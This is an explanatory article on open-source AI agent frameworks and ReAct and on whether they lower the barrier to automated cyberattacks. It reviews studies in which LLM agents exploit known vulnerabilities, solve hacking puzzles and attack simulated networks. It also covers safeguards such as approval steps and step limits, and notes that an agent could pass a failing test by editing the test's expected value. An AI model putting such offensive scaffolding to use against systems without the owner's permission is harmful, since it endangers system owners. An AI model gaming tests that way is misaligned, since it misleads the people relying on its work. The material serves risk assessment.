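# Open-source AI agent frameworks and the barrier to automated cyberattacks

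## What agent frameworks are and where they came from

An AI agent framework is a reusable software package for building agents. An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, has it carried out and reads the result, until it finishes the task or reaches a limit. Companies and hobbyists use agents to research markets, sort email, answer customers and write software. Several well-known frameworks, including LangChain, AutoGPT and CrewAI, are wholly or largely open source, which means anyone may use, change and share the published code. Breaking into a computer network also takes a long series of actions, so the same frameworks could in principle help an intruder, though how much they have helped in practice is disputed.

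### Models, scaffolds and frameworks

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that responds to text with text. On its own it cannot open a web page or run software. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model, which answers in one pass, from an agent, which works through a task by gathering what it needs, acting, seeing what happened and adjusting.

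The model can't act without other code around it. To find a company's address, for example, the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that names the search tool and the words to look for. Ordinary code runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. All the code around the model is called the scaffold, including this loop, the tools, the memory and the limits on what the agent may do. A developer can write a scaffold from scratch or use a framework, which supplies the common parts.

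Framework and model are therefore separate products, usually from different makers. An agent's knowledge of subjects such as tax law or computer security comes mostly from the model, which the framework either reaches over the internet, typically for a fee, or runs on the user's own machine. CrewAI, for instance, uses OpenAI's service by default, but users can connect a local model instead, according to its documentation. Local use depends on open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) anyone can download and run. A company that serves a model over the internet can watch for abuse and close accounts, but nobody can do this when a user runs an open-weight model locally with an open framework.

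It is harder to say how much each part contributes to an agent's ability. In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call the model a core component but only part of the agent, and complain that most security research still looks at the model alone. Shahriar and colleagues go further, concluding from a review of 274 papers that the offensive power of many security-testing agents comes from the scaffold rather than the base model. That is a judgement across many separately built systems. Measuring the two contributions requires holding one part fixed while changing the other.

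Agents also differ in how much they do without asking. Shahriar and colleagues describe this with a four-level scale. A level 0 system only makes recommendations, and a level 1 system assists a human operator. A level 2 system carries out parts of a job alone but needs approval at critical points, and a level 3 system plans and acts from start to finish with little or no human involvement. The scale measures how much authority a designer gives the system. The same model can be used in a level 1 assistant and a level 3 agent, so the term "automated attack" can cover rather different degrees of human involvement.

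### ReAct, a method

Many frameworks use ReAct, which is a method rather than a piece of software. Yao, Zhao and colleagues at Princeton University and Google published it in the paper *ReAct* in October 2022. Researchers had previously studied reasoning in writing before answering ("chain of thought") mostly separately from choosing actions in an environment. In ReAct, the model alternates between the two. It writes a thought, takes an action, reads the resulting observation, and writes the next thought.

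At step $t$ the agent has a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, the record of its observations and actions so far, and chooses its next action by a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. ReAct enlarges the set of possible actions from $A$ to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. An action $\hat{a}_t$ in $L$ is a thought, which changes nothing in the outside world and returns no observation. The agent adds the thought to its context, so that $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, and can use it in every later choice.

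Yao and colleagues tried this with PaLM-540B, an unaltered Google model guided only by a few worked examples. For questions of fact, they gave it a deliberately simple Wikipedia tool that let it search for a page, look up a phrase on it, and finish with an answer. ReAct checked factual claims with 60.9% accuracy, compared with 56.3% for reasoning alone and 58.9% for acting alone. But on questions that require several articles, it got 27.4% exactly right, slightly below the 29.4% for reasoning alone. Combining ReAct with repeated chain-of-thought answers did better on both tests than either method alone. ReAct's gains were larger in two simulated environments. It beat systems trained specifically for the task by 34 percentage points in a text game of household chores and by 10 points on a shopping website.

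The team also read 200 of the runs by hand. Invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures under reasoning alone and none under ReAct. But faulty reasoning accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% under reasoning alone. One frequent pattern in these ReAct failures was a loop in which the model repeated the same thoughts and actions.

Researchers disagree about why ReAct works. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports experiments in which performance depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the task, rather than on interleaving thoughts with actions or on the content of the thoughts. Changes as small as using synonyms could upset the results. These findings weaken the claim that writing down thoughts makes a model plan better. They are weaker evidence against the simpler loop that the frameworks adopted,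 in which a model acts, reads the outcome and acts again. ReAct is still used well outside security. For example, *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), a paper on industrial 3D printing, presents it as a general paradigm for letting a model use tools and learn from feedback. The method cannot be withdrawn, because any programmer who has read the ReAct paper can write the loop.

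### LangChain, AutoGPT and CrewAI

LangChain was released on 24 October 2022, the same month as ReAct (Chase, 2024, *LangChain's Second Birthday*). Its founder, Harrison Chase, had noticed that people experimenting with language models kept repeating a few patterns, and he collected these in a package of perhaps 800 lines. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, describes the first contribution to the code as a light wrapper for filling in prompt templates. ChatGPT came out a month after LangChain's release, and demand for LangChain grew rapidly. The package soon offered connections to many models and databases, along with templates that let a developer start a common type of application in five lines of code (Chase, 2025, *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*).

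By the summer of 2023 developers were complaining that these conveniences got in the way when they wanted to customise anything. In response, the company Chase had co-founded in February 2023 released LangGraph, a second package that gives developers more control, in early 2024. Version 1.0 of LangChain followed in October 2025, rebuilt on top of LangGraph and centred on the tool-calling loop, which Chase calls "now synonymous with 'agents'". At the same time, the company announced $125 million in new funding and reported 80 million downloads a month. Downloads far exceed users because automated systems fetch such packages repeatedly; Chase puts the number of developers at "over a million". LangChain still works with models from many makers, which Chase counts among its main benefits.

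AutoGPT began as a program that people could run, whereas LangChain was a set of components to build with. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates AutoGPT's repository to 16 March 2023, two weeks before the public demonstration of 30 March. Its creator, Toran Bruce Richards, built it on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. A user stated a goal, and the program chained together the model's outputs to pursue it, with access to web searches and stored files. The early project page, which spelled the name Auto-GPT, described the program as "just an experiment" and warned that it was expensive to run and might do poorly on complex business tasks. By default, users had to approve each action. An optional mode removed this step, but the developers advised against using it because it was potentially dangerous.

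That early page survives in a fork, an independent copy of a software project that others can keep and change. Ecosyste.ms counted 45,958 forks of AutoGPT in September 2025. Making a fork takes one click, so the count is a poor measure of active use, but it shows how widely the code had spread. Some forks have their own maintainers. Textualization's *AutoGPT-Classic*, which has no tie to the original company, preserves the older agent with some updates and carries a warning that it receives no security fixes. Copies like these stay available whatever the original developers decide.

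Meanwhile, the original developers changed course and announced a product that lets users with little programming knowledge assemble agents from ready-made blocks (Richards, 2024, *Introducing the AutoGPT Platform*). Most of the older code kept the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use. The new platform came under the Polyform Shield licence, which lets others read and run the code but bars them from building competing products. Many programmers would not call that open source. The restriction makes little difference to misuse, since it does not stop an intruder from running the software. By November 2026 AutoGPT was advertising "a team of AI experts" for research, sales and office work, which customers could use as a hosted service or install on their own computers.

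[Correction: the bracketed marker that ends the paragraph above is a drafting slip and should be deleted. The section continues here.]

AutoGPT's *What's New* (2026) lists updates up to 4 November 2026, while the documentation files the original agent under AutoGPT "Classic (unsupported)".

CrewAI came last of the three, in late 2023. João Moura designed it around teams of agents. A developer gives each agent a role and a goal, and the agents divide the work. The first version could only run tasks one after another, and its source code fitted in an 8.3-kilobyte file. In 2024 the package still relied on LangChain's code, according to the dependency list Moura published. It has since become a standalone framework under the MIT licence, with a paid suite for companies that want monitoring and support. CrewAI had reached version 1.15.20 by September 2026, according to its release notes, and new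 versions were coming out every few days or weeks.

Newer open agents include OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. These are closer to finished assistants than to kits. A person can install one and give it instructions without first writing a scaffold. AutoGPT's platform has moved in the same direction. By late 2026, building an agent often no longer required a programmer, as it had in 2022.

### Frameworks made for offensive work

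LangChain, AutoGPT and CrewAI are general-purpose frameworks. Other developers have built frameworks specifically for security work, much of it penetration testing, in which a specialist looks for weaknesses in a system by attacking it with the owner's permission. A test follows roughly the same stages as a real intrusion, from gathering information about the target to finding a weakness, exploiting it and seeing what else can be reached. The difference is that the owner has given permission, which software cannot easily verify.

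The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses the term "agentic offensive framework" for frameworks, such as ARTEX and Cairn, that are made to automate stages of offensive cyber activity. If attackers mostly use these specialised tools, restricting the open release of general-purpose frameworks such as LangChain would achieve little and would burden many ordinary developers.

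Xu and colleagues divide the field into the security of agents themselves and the use of agents in cyber offence and defence. Hidden instructions that mislead an agent, or flaws in a framework's code, endanger the people who run agents. Evidence about attacks on agents does not show whether open frameworks have made it easier to carry out attacks with agents.

### The four parts of the barrier to entry

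The barrier to entry is the skill, working time, money and coordination that people need to carry out an attack. A framework can lower one of these requirements without changing the others.

Skill is the knowledge to find and exploit a weakness, and the judgement to recover when something fails. Frameworks have reduced the skill needed to build an agent, but knowledge of intrusion still has to come from the model, the user or a specialised tool. Working time is the hours that people put in. An agent that runs unattended can save an expert many hours without adding to a beginner's skill, so faster attacks do not by themselves show that more people can carry them out.

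Money covers model fees, computers and an attacker's other purchases. The frameworks are free, but the models often aren't. Auto-GPT's developers wrote in 2023 that a full day of development could easily cost $20 in fees. An attacker who runs an open-weight model pays for hardware instead. Coordination is the effort of dividing an attack among several people and keeping them in step. Frameworks that run teams of agents might let one person do the work of a group, but a division of labour that suits market research may not suit an intrusion.

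The marginal risk of open release is the harm that results from saving people work they could not have avoided without it. Some automation was already possible without open frameworks. Xu and colleagues trace automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws back to a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, years before language models could use tools. The ReAct paper is public, and the first versions of LangChain and CrewAI were small enough for a competent programmer to write something similar. For that programmer, an open framework mainly saves time. Someone who cannot program stands to gain more, provided that the model can supply the knowledge of intrusion that the framework lacks.

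## What the frameworks provide, from their code and documentation

The time a framework saves depends on how much code a developer would otherwise have to write. The example of an agent fixing a small bug illustrates most of that code. Suppose an online shop has a program that calculates what customers owe. An automated test checks that three items at €19.99 each, with a 20% discount, come to €47.98. The program returns €47.97, so the test fails. The developer wants an agent to find the cause and propose a fix.

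The cause is that the program rounds each discounted price from €15.992 to €15.99 before adding the three, when it should add them first and then round the total. An agent that has never seen the code has to run the test, read it, find the function that calculates the total, try a change and run all the tests again. That might take ten steps. A fault that is harder to find in a larger program could take 40.

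### The reason-act-observe loop

The developer first needs code that runs each tool call and sends the growing history back to the model. LangChain provides this as a single function, which repeats the cycle until the model replies without requesting a tool. LangChain's current documentation defines an agent as a model plus a "harness", its word for a scaffold.

LangChain's *Agents* describes the loop as an instance of ReAct. For the failing test, the model might first write that it should see the failure for itself, then call the tool that runs the test. The result shows a total one cent too low, which suggests rounding, so the model's next thought can be to look for where the program rounds. Without that result, the model would have to guess the cause from the goal alone.

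CrewAI runs a similar loop, but the developer starts by describing the agent's role, goal and "backstory", all of which shape its behaviour, according to CrewAI's *Agents*. In AutoGPT's current platform, according to its *Agent Builder Guide*, a person places blocks on a canvas, each of which performs a single action, and draws lines along which data passes between blocks. The person therefore fixes most of the order in advance, although the workflow can still branch because some blocks contain a language model and others make decisions. This suits a routine such as running tests every night and emailing the results. It suits the search for an unknown fault less well, because the right second step depends on the result of the first.

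In the original ReAct experiments, Yao and colleagues measured what the written thoughts add to such a loop. They tested the model on 134 unseen tasks in the household game, using six different sets of worked examples. With the best set, ReAct completed 71% of the tasks. The best result without written thoughts was 45%, and BUTLER, an earlier system trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task, completed 37%. ReAct's results varied widely with the choice of examples, averaging 57% over the six sets and falling to 48% with the worst. On the simulated shopping site, ReAct met every requirement of the customer's request in 40% of 500 cases, compared with 30.1% without thoughts and 59.6% for human experts.

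The team also tested a narrower kind of thought, limited to the state of the game and what the model still had to do. The best result dropped from 71% to 53%. Yao and colleagues attribute the drop to the narrower thoughts not breaking a goal into parts or using common sense about where an object is likely to be.

These results are too old to show much about what an agent can do in late 2026, but one still bears on frameworks. When ReAct was tested on two smaller versions of the same model, with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, it did worse than all three alternatives on questions that require several articles. After those models were trained further on 3,000 successful runs, ReAct did better than all three. The loop was the same in both cases, so whether it helped depended on the model.

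### Tools

Without a framework, a developer has to write three things for each tool: a description the model can read, code that checks the model's request, and code that turns the result into text. With LangChain, the developer writes only the tool itself, because LangChain agents accept ordinary functions in the programming language Python. The repair job needs at least three tools, to search the code, read a file and run the tests. LangChain has ready-made tools for finding and searching files and for running commands. The developer can run the commands in an isolated container so that a mistake does not affect the rest of the computer.

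CrewAI agents start with no tools, but developers can add them from CrewAI's own collection or from LangChain's. CrewAI has removed a tool that let agents run code and now directs developers to outside services that run code in isolation. AutoGPT's platform has hundreds of blocks that connect to outside services, and users supply a password or access key where a service requires one.

LangChain warns that giving a model too many tools can overwhelm it and lead to more errors. One of LangChain's optional components therefore uses a model to pick the relevant tools before the main model receives them.

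The list of tools also limits what an agent can do. Yao and colleagues relied on this for safety, so their agent could read Wikipedia but not edit it, and it could not make real purchases on the simulated shopping site. Likewise, a developer who wants only a diagnosis of the failing test can leave out any tool that changes files.

### Memory, saved state and the cost of long runs

A language model does not remember the previous call. The scaffold has to send the history again at every step, and this makes long runs expensive. Model makers usually charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Suppose each step of the repair adds 1,000 tokens of reasoning, requests and results. The model then processes 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 40,000 at the fortieth. The total is

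$$1{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \cdots + 40) = 1{,}000 \times \frac{40 \times 41}{2} = 820{,}000 \text{ tokens.}$$

The history is 40,000 tokens long, so the model has processed about 20 times as much text as the run produced. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a run of 80 steps would process 3.24 million tokens, about four times as many.

Two techniques lower the bill. With caching, the model provider stores the computation for the unchanged beginning of the text and charges less when that beginning is sent again. With summarising, the scaffold replaces old history with a short summary. If the repair agent condensed its history to 1,000 tokens after every ten steps, it would process about 280,000 tokens over the 40 steps, including the input for writing the summaries.

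Every model also has a context window, the largest amount of text it can take in at once, and a long enough run will fill it. Without a framework, a developer would have to measure the history, decide what to cut and write the code to do it. LangChain can summarise older messages when the history reaches a size the developer chooses, and by default it keeps the latest 20 messages intact. Another LangChain component deletes all but the three most recent tool results once the history passes 100,000 tokens. CrewAI automatically summarises the history when it outgrows the context window, unless the developer has set the run to stop instead.

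A summary can omit an important detail. If it recorded only that "the total was slightly wrong", the repair agent would not know that the error was one cent, which pointed to rounding. CrewAI recommends stopping rather than summarising for legal work, finance and code review, where a missing detail could do damage.

Frameworks also save an agent's work outside the model. LangChain's *Persistence* describes two ways to do this in LangGraph, the company's package for long-running agents. A "checkpointer" saves the state of a single run at every step, so if the computer crashes at step 12, the agent can resume from there rather than start again. A "store" keeps information from one run to the next. It could record that this shop rounds only the final total, which would save time when a similar test fails next month.

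The developer still has to connect a database for snapshots to survive a restart, because LangGraph's simplest checkpointer stores them only in the computer's working memory. But the framework supplies the snapshot format and the code that restores them. That code is harder to write well than the loop, and it matters more as runs get longer.

### Planning and task lists

A long job needs some record of what the agent has done and what remains. LangChain provides a tool for writing a to-do list and standing instructions for using it. For the failing test, the model might plan to reproduce the failure, locate the calculation, find the cause, try a repair and rerun every test. CrewAI has an optional setting that makes an agent draw up a plan before it starts. *What is AutoGPT?*, an IBM explainer by Belcic, describes how AutoGPT split a user's goal into smaller tasks and worked through them.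 On AutoGPT's newer platform, the person who connects the blocks does much of this planning.

In LangChain and CrewAI, the model writes the plan. The plan can keep an agent from losing track of its steps, but it cannot correct a mistaken idea of what caused a problem. If the model wrongly blames the tax rate at the outset, it will plan steps that take it through the tax code. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* raised doubts about ReAct's gains, so a planning feature may not make a model better at planning.

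LangChain lets a developer write a rubric that defines when the agent's work is finished. The agent assesses its own work and continues until the work meets the rubric or the agent reaches a maximum number of attempts. For the repair job, the rubric might require that all the tests pass and that the agent has not changed them, since it could also make the failing test pass by changing the total that the test expects.

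### Dividing the work among several agents

One agent can handle the rounding mistake, but in a much larger program, searching for the cause might fill the agent's context window with unrelated code. The developer could instead have one agent search the code and report in a few lines while another keeps track of the repair. Without a framework, the developer would have to write code that starts the extra agents, gives each one its task, keeps their histories separate and collects the results.

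In LangChain, the main agent hands a task to a "subagent" through a tool call. Each subagent has its own history and can have its own model and tools, and several can run in parallel. In CrewAI, a developer might set up one agent as an investigator, another as a programmer and a third as a reviewer. These agents can't pass work to one another unless the developer allows it.

A role in CrewAI is text that the model reads. Describing an agent as an expert Python developer may change how it approaches the code, but it does not add to the model's knowledge of Python. If all three agents use the same model, the reviewer may well miss the programmer's mistakes.

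Shahriar and colleagues found that most of the agents in the security research they surveyed still work alone. When several agents share the work, usually one plans and one or more carry out the steps. They note that this allows specialisation and parallel work, but makes it harder to tell which component caused a given behaviour. Their count suggests that running a team is less central to security agents than CrewAI's design might imply. CrewAI removes the programming needed to coordinate several agents, but this does not show that several do better than one.

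### Errors and the value of feedback

Tools fail for ordinary reasons, such as a lost connection or a misspelt file name, and in a simple program any of these could end the run. LangChain can send the error to the model as a message, so that the model can correct the file name and try again. It can also retry a failed tool call automatically, twice by default, with a longer wait before the second retry. CrewAI also allows two retries. In AutoGPT, a block that fails sends data out through an "error pin", which the person who built the workflow can connect to an alternative route or use to show the error to the user.

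Automatic retries handle lost connections, but not a tool call that runs without error and was the wrong one to make. If the repair agent reads the wrong file, no error occurs. The model has to identify the file as irrelevant from its contents, which it can do only because the loop returns the result.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters over a long run. Suppose the repair takes 40 steps, each of which succeeds 95% of the time, and a single uncorrected failure ruins the job. The chance that all 40 steps succeed is

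$$0.95^{40} \approx 0.13.$$

Now suppose the agent notices every failure and tries the step once more. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens with probability $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$. The chance that the whole run succeeds rises to

$$(1 - 0.0025)^{40} \approx 0.90.$$

All of the improvement from 13% to 90% comes from noticing failures and trying again, since the model is no better at any single attempt. If the agent catches only half of its failures, each step succeeds with probability $0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.5 \times 0.95 \approx 0.974$, and the whole run succeeds about 35% of the time.

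The calculation assumes that every step is equally difficult, that one failure does not make another more likely, that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, and that a failed attempt leaves nothing to repair. None of these assumptions holds for real agents. If the model misinterprets how the shop calculates discounts, the same error will probably spoil the second attempt and the steps after it. The repetitive loops in the ReAct experiments show the same problem. Yao and colleagues also found that in 23% of the failed runs, a search had returned nothing useful and the model then had difficulty recovering.

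For these reasons, 90% is probably too high for an agent that gets one retry. But a real agent may retry more than once or find another approach, and many of its steps may not be essential. Either figure could therefore be too high or too low, and neither is a forecast of what a particular agent will achieve.

Much depends on how clearly a task shows that an attempt has failed. Software tests do this unusually well because they pass or fail within seconds. Shahriar and colleagues found that security agents cluster in the stages of work that give immediate, verifiable feedback, which are finding and exploiting weaknesses in offensive work and detection and repair in defensive work. The arithmetic predicts this pattern, although researchers may also choose such tasks because they are easy to score.

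### Logs, step limits and human approval

When the repair agent gives a wrong answer, the developer needs to find the step that caused it, such as reading an old copy of the pricing code instead of the current one. Without a framework, the developer has to write code that records every message, request and result in readable form. LangChain's *LangGraph overview* points developers to LangSmith, a separate platform from the same company that records and displays an agent's path. CrewAI can keep detailed logs, though these are off by default, and can run a function of the developer's choice after each step. AutoGPT shows a coloured bead moving along the lines between blocks as data passes through.

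Limits stop an agent from running indefinitely. Yao and colleagues allowed seven steps for questions that require several articles and five for checking facts, because they found that more steps did not improve the results. By late 2026, LangChain's standard function allowed 9,999 steps by default, though the company recommends setting a lower limit for agents in regular use. A limit this high is a last resort against endless loops and does not show how long agents usually run. CrewAI's guide to agents gives a lower default of 20 rounds, after which the agent must give its best answer, although an example elsewhere in its documentation gives 25. A developer can also limit the time a task may take and the number of requests per minute.

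LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes how a developer can choose which tools an agent needs human approval to use. The repair agent might read files freely but pause before changing one. A person can then approve the change, alter it, or reject it and explain why. If the tool is one that asks the user a question, the person can type the answer. The scaffold saves the state of the run during the pause, so the person can reply hours later. A developer writing this from scratch would have to build a way to suspend the agent, show someone the proposed action and restart from the same point.

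LangChain is also testing a component that uses a second model, instead of a person, to review tool calls. The model estimates the probability that a call is risky or goes beyond what the user authorised, and the scaffold blocks the call if that probability is at least 50%. The model checks only calls to tools the developer listed.

Adding an approval step can move an agent down the autonomy scale of Shahriar and colleagues without any change to its model. In open-source frameworks, the developer decides whether to require approval and whether to limit steps, time and spending. These features help developers avoid serious mistakes, but they were not designed to restrain developers who mean harm, and LangChain and CrewAI cannot enforce them when the software runs on someone else's computer.

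### Why the same parts serve any goal

None of this code is specific to rounding or online shops. If the developer changes the goal and replaces the test tools with a flight search and a calendar, the same loop, memory and retries can plan a trip. The company presents LangGraph as infrastructure for "*any* long-running, stateful workflow or agent" and leaves the instructions and overall design to the developer. The loop, saved state and retries work the same way in a penetration test as in a criminal intrusion.

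Ability and domain knowledge still have to come from the model or the user. CrewAI lets a developer attach documents for an agent to consult, but somebody has to have the right documents and be able to recognise them. A shop's developer can explain how the company calculates discounts, but a beginner in computer security has no such knowledge to add.

The frameworks also don't provide access. The repair agent works because the shop's developer already has the code and is allowed to run the tests. AutoGPT can store a user's password for an outside service and use it in a workflow, but the user must have the password first. An intruder usually starts without access, and getting it is a large part of the attack. The user also supplies the goal, lawful or not.

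The frameworks mostly supply routine engineering. This saves a programmer little work on a short task such as the rounding mistake, but more on a long, unattended run, which needs saved state, a way to shorten the history, and sensible error handling. Multi-step attacks are runs of this kind, as are most of the business uses that LangChain and CrewAI advertise. Even for these, the frameworks probably save less work than they did in 2023, because language models can now write much of this code on request. A public framework still has the advantage that thousands of other developers have already run into its bugs.

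## Experiments that vary the framework or the model

Frameworks save a developer time, but that does not show that they make an agent any better at breaking into systems. To find out, researchers can run one model in several scaffolds on the same tasks, or several models in one scaffold. If $S(m, f)$ is the share of tasks that model $m$ completes in scaffold $f$, the two comparisons are

$$\text{scaffold gap} = S(m, f_2) - S(m, f_1), \qquad \text{model gap} = S(m_2, f) - S(m_1, f).$$

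The size of each gap depends on what the researchers hold fixed. A scaffold's tools may not help a model that is too weak to use them or strong enough to do without them, so the relative contributions of scaffold and model vary between agents. The UK government's AI Security Institute studied the effect of larger computing budgets with the testing company Irregular, and said it could not precisely quantify how much the scaffold and the model each contributed.

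Shahriar and colleagues credited the scaffold with much of the offensive power of security agents. The opposing claim is that a strong enough model does well in almost any scaffold, so elaborate designs become unnecessary as models improve.

### Ten models in one LangChain scaffold

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment with LangChain. The researchers collected 15 one-day vulnerabilities, which are publicly known flaws that the target's owner has not yet fixed. Nearly all came from a public database of flaws in real software. They rebuilt the vulnerable software in an isolated environment, then gave an agent the public description of each flaw and some general tools, such as a web browser. The agent used LangChain's version of ReAct and needed only 91 lines of code, including those for debugging.

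The team ran ten models in this scaffold. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) in at least one of five attempts. GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models exploited none. Two open-source vulnerability scanners also scored zero, but the comparison is weak because scanners can't carry out an attack by themselves and the team could not run them on several of the flaws.

The gap between models was 87 percentage points. The scaffold was nearly the same for all ten models, but the two OpenAI models ran through OpenAI's own service for building agents. This difference cannot explain the whole gap, since GPT-3.5 used the same service and failed every time.

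A single attempt by GPT-4 succeeded only 40% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 40% chance, at least one of five would succeed with probability

$$1 - 0.6^5 \approx 0.92,$$

so trying again is enough to account for the difference between 40% and 87%. The sample was also small. With 13 successes in 15, the true five-attempt rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

In early 2024, GPT-4 also depended heavily on the descriptions. Without them, it exploited one of the 15 flaws, or 7%. It correctly identified five but could exploit only one of those. The scaffold and model were the same in both tests, so the 80-point drop came from the missing descriptions.

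An attempt cost $3.52 on average, or $8.80 per success. Fang and colleagues estimated that a human expert's time would cost roughly $25 per flaw. Nearly all the cost of an attempt came from text the model read, because web pages and logs filled the history. The model read about 347,000 tokens per run and wrote 1,700.

The same group had earlier tested GPT-4 agents on isolated websites. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) reports that the agents' performance there fell dramatically without reference documents or detailed instructions. An agent's setup can therefore greatly affect its performance even when the model stays the same.

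Fang and colleagues suspected that planning and helper agents would improve their results, and the group's follow-up tested teams of agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that the teams exploited unpublished flaws, and calls this a qualitative advance over older automated methods. The result supports the case for elaborate scaffolds, since the single agent had nearly always failed without a description of the flaw. But a team can make many more calls to the model than a single agent. Measuring how much of the gain comes from dividing the work would require testing a single agent on the same flaws with the same number of model calls.

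### Plain agents on security puzzles

Many experiments use capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles instead of real flaws. The solver attacks a deliberately vulnerable system to recover a hidden piece of text, the flag, so scoring requires no judgement and researchers can repeat a test under identical conditions. *AgentLSD* (2026), a paper on how security agents respond to deception, acknowledges that these puzzles model real security work imperfectly, because designers build them as puzzles rather than taking them from systems in use.

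In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research (2024) tested agents on a popular set of 100 hacking puzzles at high-school level. They excluded 15 that the agents had no fair chance of solving, mostly because the puzzles relied on unavailable internet resources. Their best agent, a slightly extended ReAct loop, solved 81 of the remaining 85 (95%). EnIGMA, an earlier and more elaborate scaffold from another team, had solved 72 of the full 100. Turtayev and colleagues concluded that bringing out abilities a model already has may take little engineering.

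The difference between 95% and 72% exaggerates the plain agent's advantage. If EnIGMA failed all 15 of the excluded puzzles, its score on the other 85 was 72/85, or 85%. The plain agent also had five attempts at each puzzle, whereas EnIGMA's test did not use repeated attempts, according to a table in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* by Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025). The result is good evidence that a plain scaffold can match an elaborate one on easy puzzles, but much weaker evidence that it does better.

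Palisade's runs show gaps both between models and between scaffolds. In the scaffold that came with the puzzles, with one attempt at each, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85, GPT-4 solved 40 and o1-preview solved 49, a gap of 27 percentage points between the weakest and strongest models. With ten attempts, GPT-4o solved 43, about half of the puzzles. In the team's first ReAct agent, it solved 83%, roughly 33 points more. The team had also changed the tools and several limits, so this gain reflects the changes to the whole scaffold, not just ReAct.

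The researchers then changed one part of their best agent at a time. With a smaller main model, the agent solved ten fewer puzzles. Removing or weakening a single part of the scaffold reduced the number solved by three to eight. A drop of three could easily be chance, since the team had seen agents solve a puzzle once and fail it on the next attempt with identical settings. The team also built a more complicated agent for the puzzles that were still unsolved, but it did no better than the simpler one.

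Some of these scores are probably too high, because the models may have seen the puzzles during training. One agent occasionally produced the flag for a different puzzle. When the team asked an agent to submit flags without solving the puzzles, it got nine right, though seven of those puzzles appeared straightforward. Prior exposure would inflate the scores in every scaffold, so the 95% is more doubtful than the gaps between scaffolds that use the same model.

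In other comparisons, the scaffold made more of a difference. Turtayev and colleagues cite Project Naptime, in which Google's Project Zero security team improved on Meta's published results through agent design. Scores rose from 5% to 100% in one category of Meta's tests and from 24% to 76% in another.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that, on a harder set of 200 puzzles from a New York University competition, a scaffold called D-CIPHER solved 38 (19.0%) and EnIGMA solved 27 (13.5%). The survey attributes the difference to the design of the scaffold, which is right only if the two teams used equally capable models. It also warns against comparing most other published scores, because the teams used different puzzles and different measures of success.

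### One model, several scaffolds

Wei and colleagues tested how far an attacker with little money could improve an agent built on a single open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. They used puzzles from the same high-school set that Palisade used, 54 for development and 36 for the final test. Before any improvements, the agent solved 58% of the test puzzles per attempt.

The researchers tried five kinds of change. Some altered the scaffold or its instructions, one retrained the model, and others allowed more attempts or more steps. The most effective change raised the success rate by more than 40%, from 58% to above 81%, or about eight more puzzles out of 36. It cost less than $36 in computing and required no outside expertise or stronger model. In one trial the model revised its own scaffold and found a version that beat the original, although scores varied widely between versions.

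Part of the gain depends on being able to start again. When $c$ of $n$ runs on a puzzle succeed, the chance that a random selection of $k$ runs contains at least one success is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

A puzzle that the agent solves in 3 of 12 runs therefore counts as 25% when the agent gets one attempt and as 84% when it gets five. An attacker who has a copy of a program can make as many attempts as the budget allows, but a live network may lock an account or block a visitor after a few failures. Wei and colleagues found that on a small budget, the main risk comes from improvements that usually work only where the attacker can reset the target.

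The test was so small that solving one more puzzle would raise the score by nearly three points, and it covered only one model, which newer models surpassed long ago. It still shows that a model's first score with a scaffold can be well below what the same model can achieve after some inexpensive adjustment.

*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) compares several quite different scaffolds around one model, with the same budget for each challenge. The scaffolds include general coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, and software made for security work. The paper concludes that a combination of scaffolds works better than any single one. It also presents its own system for combining them, so the researchers were testing their own product. A combination also benefits from giving the model several attempts. Palisade's GPT-4o solved 17 more puzzles when given ten attempts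 in the same scaffold, so a combination should be shown to beat the same number of repeat runs in one scaffold before its gains are attributed to variety.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports performance differences both between scaffolds and between models on a real network, so the differences between scaffolds are not limited to puzzles.

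### Stronger models on simulated networks

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* points out that a model can do well on separate tasks and still fail when it has to put them in order or recover from its own errors. The AI Security Institute tests for this with cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to work through from first access to a final goal. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small company. A second range, "Cooling Tower", was harder for the models to complete.

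The AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges, the company network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose with the logarithm of the computing used, so each tenfold increase in the budget added roughly the same amount of progress. The institute saw no plateau. Its work with Irregular also showed gains from larger budgets, with about 8% of the institute's tasks solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. A scaffold that ended runs too early would have missed these successes and understated the model's ability.

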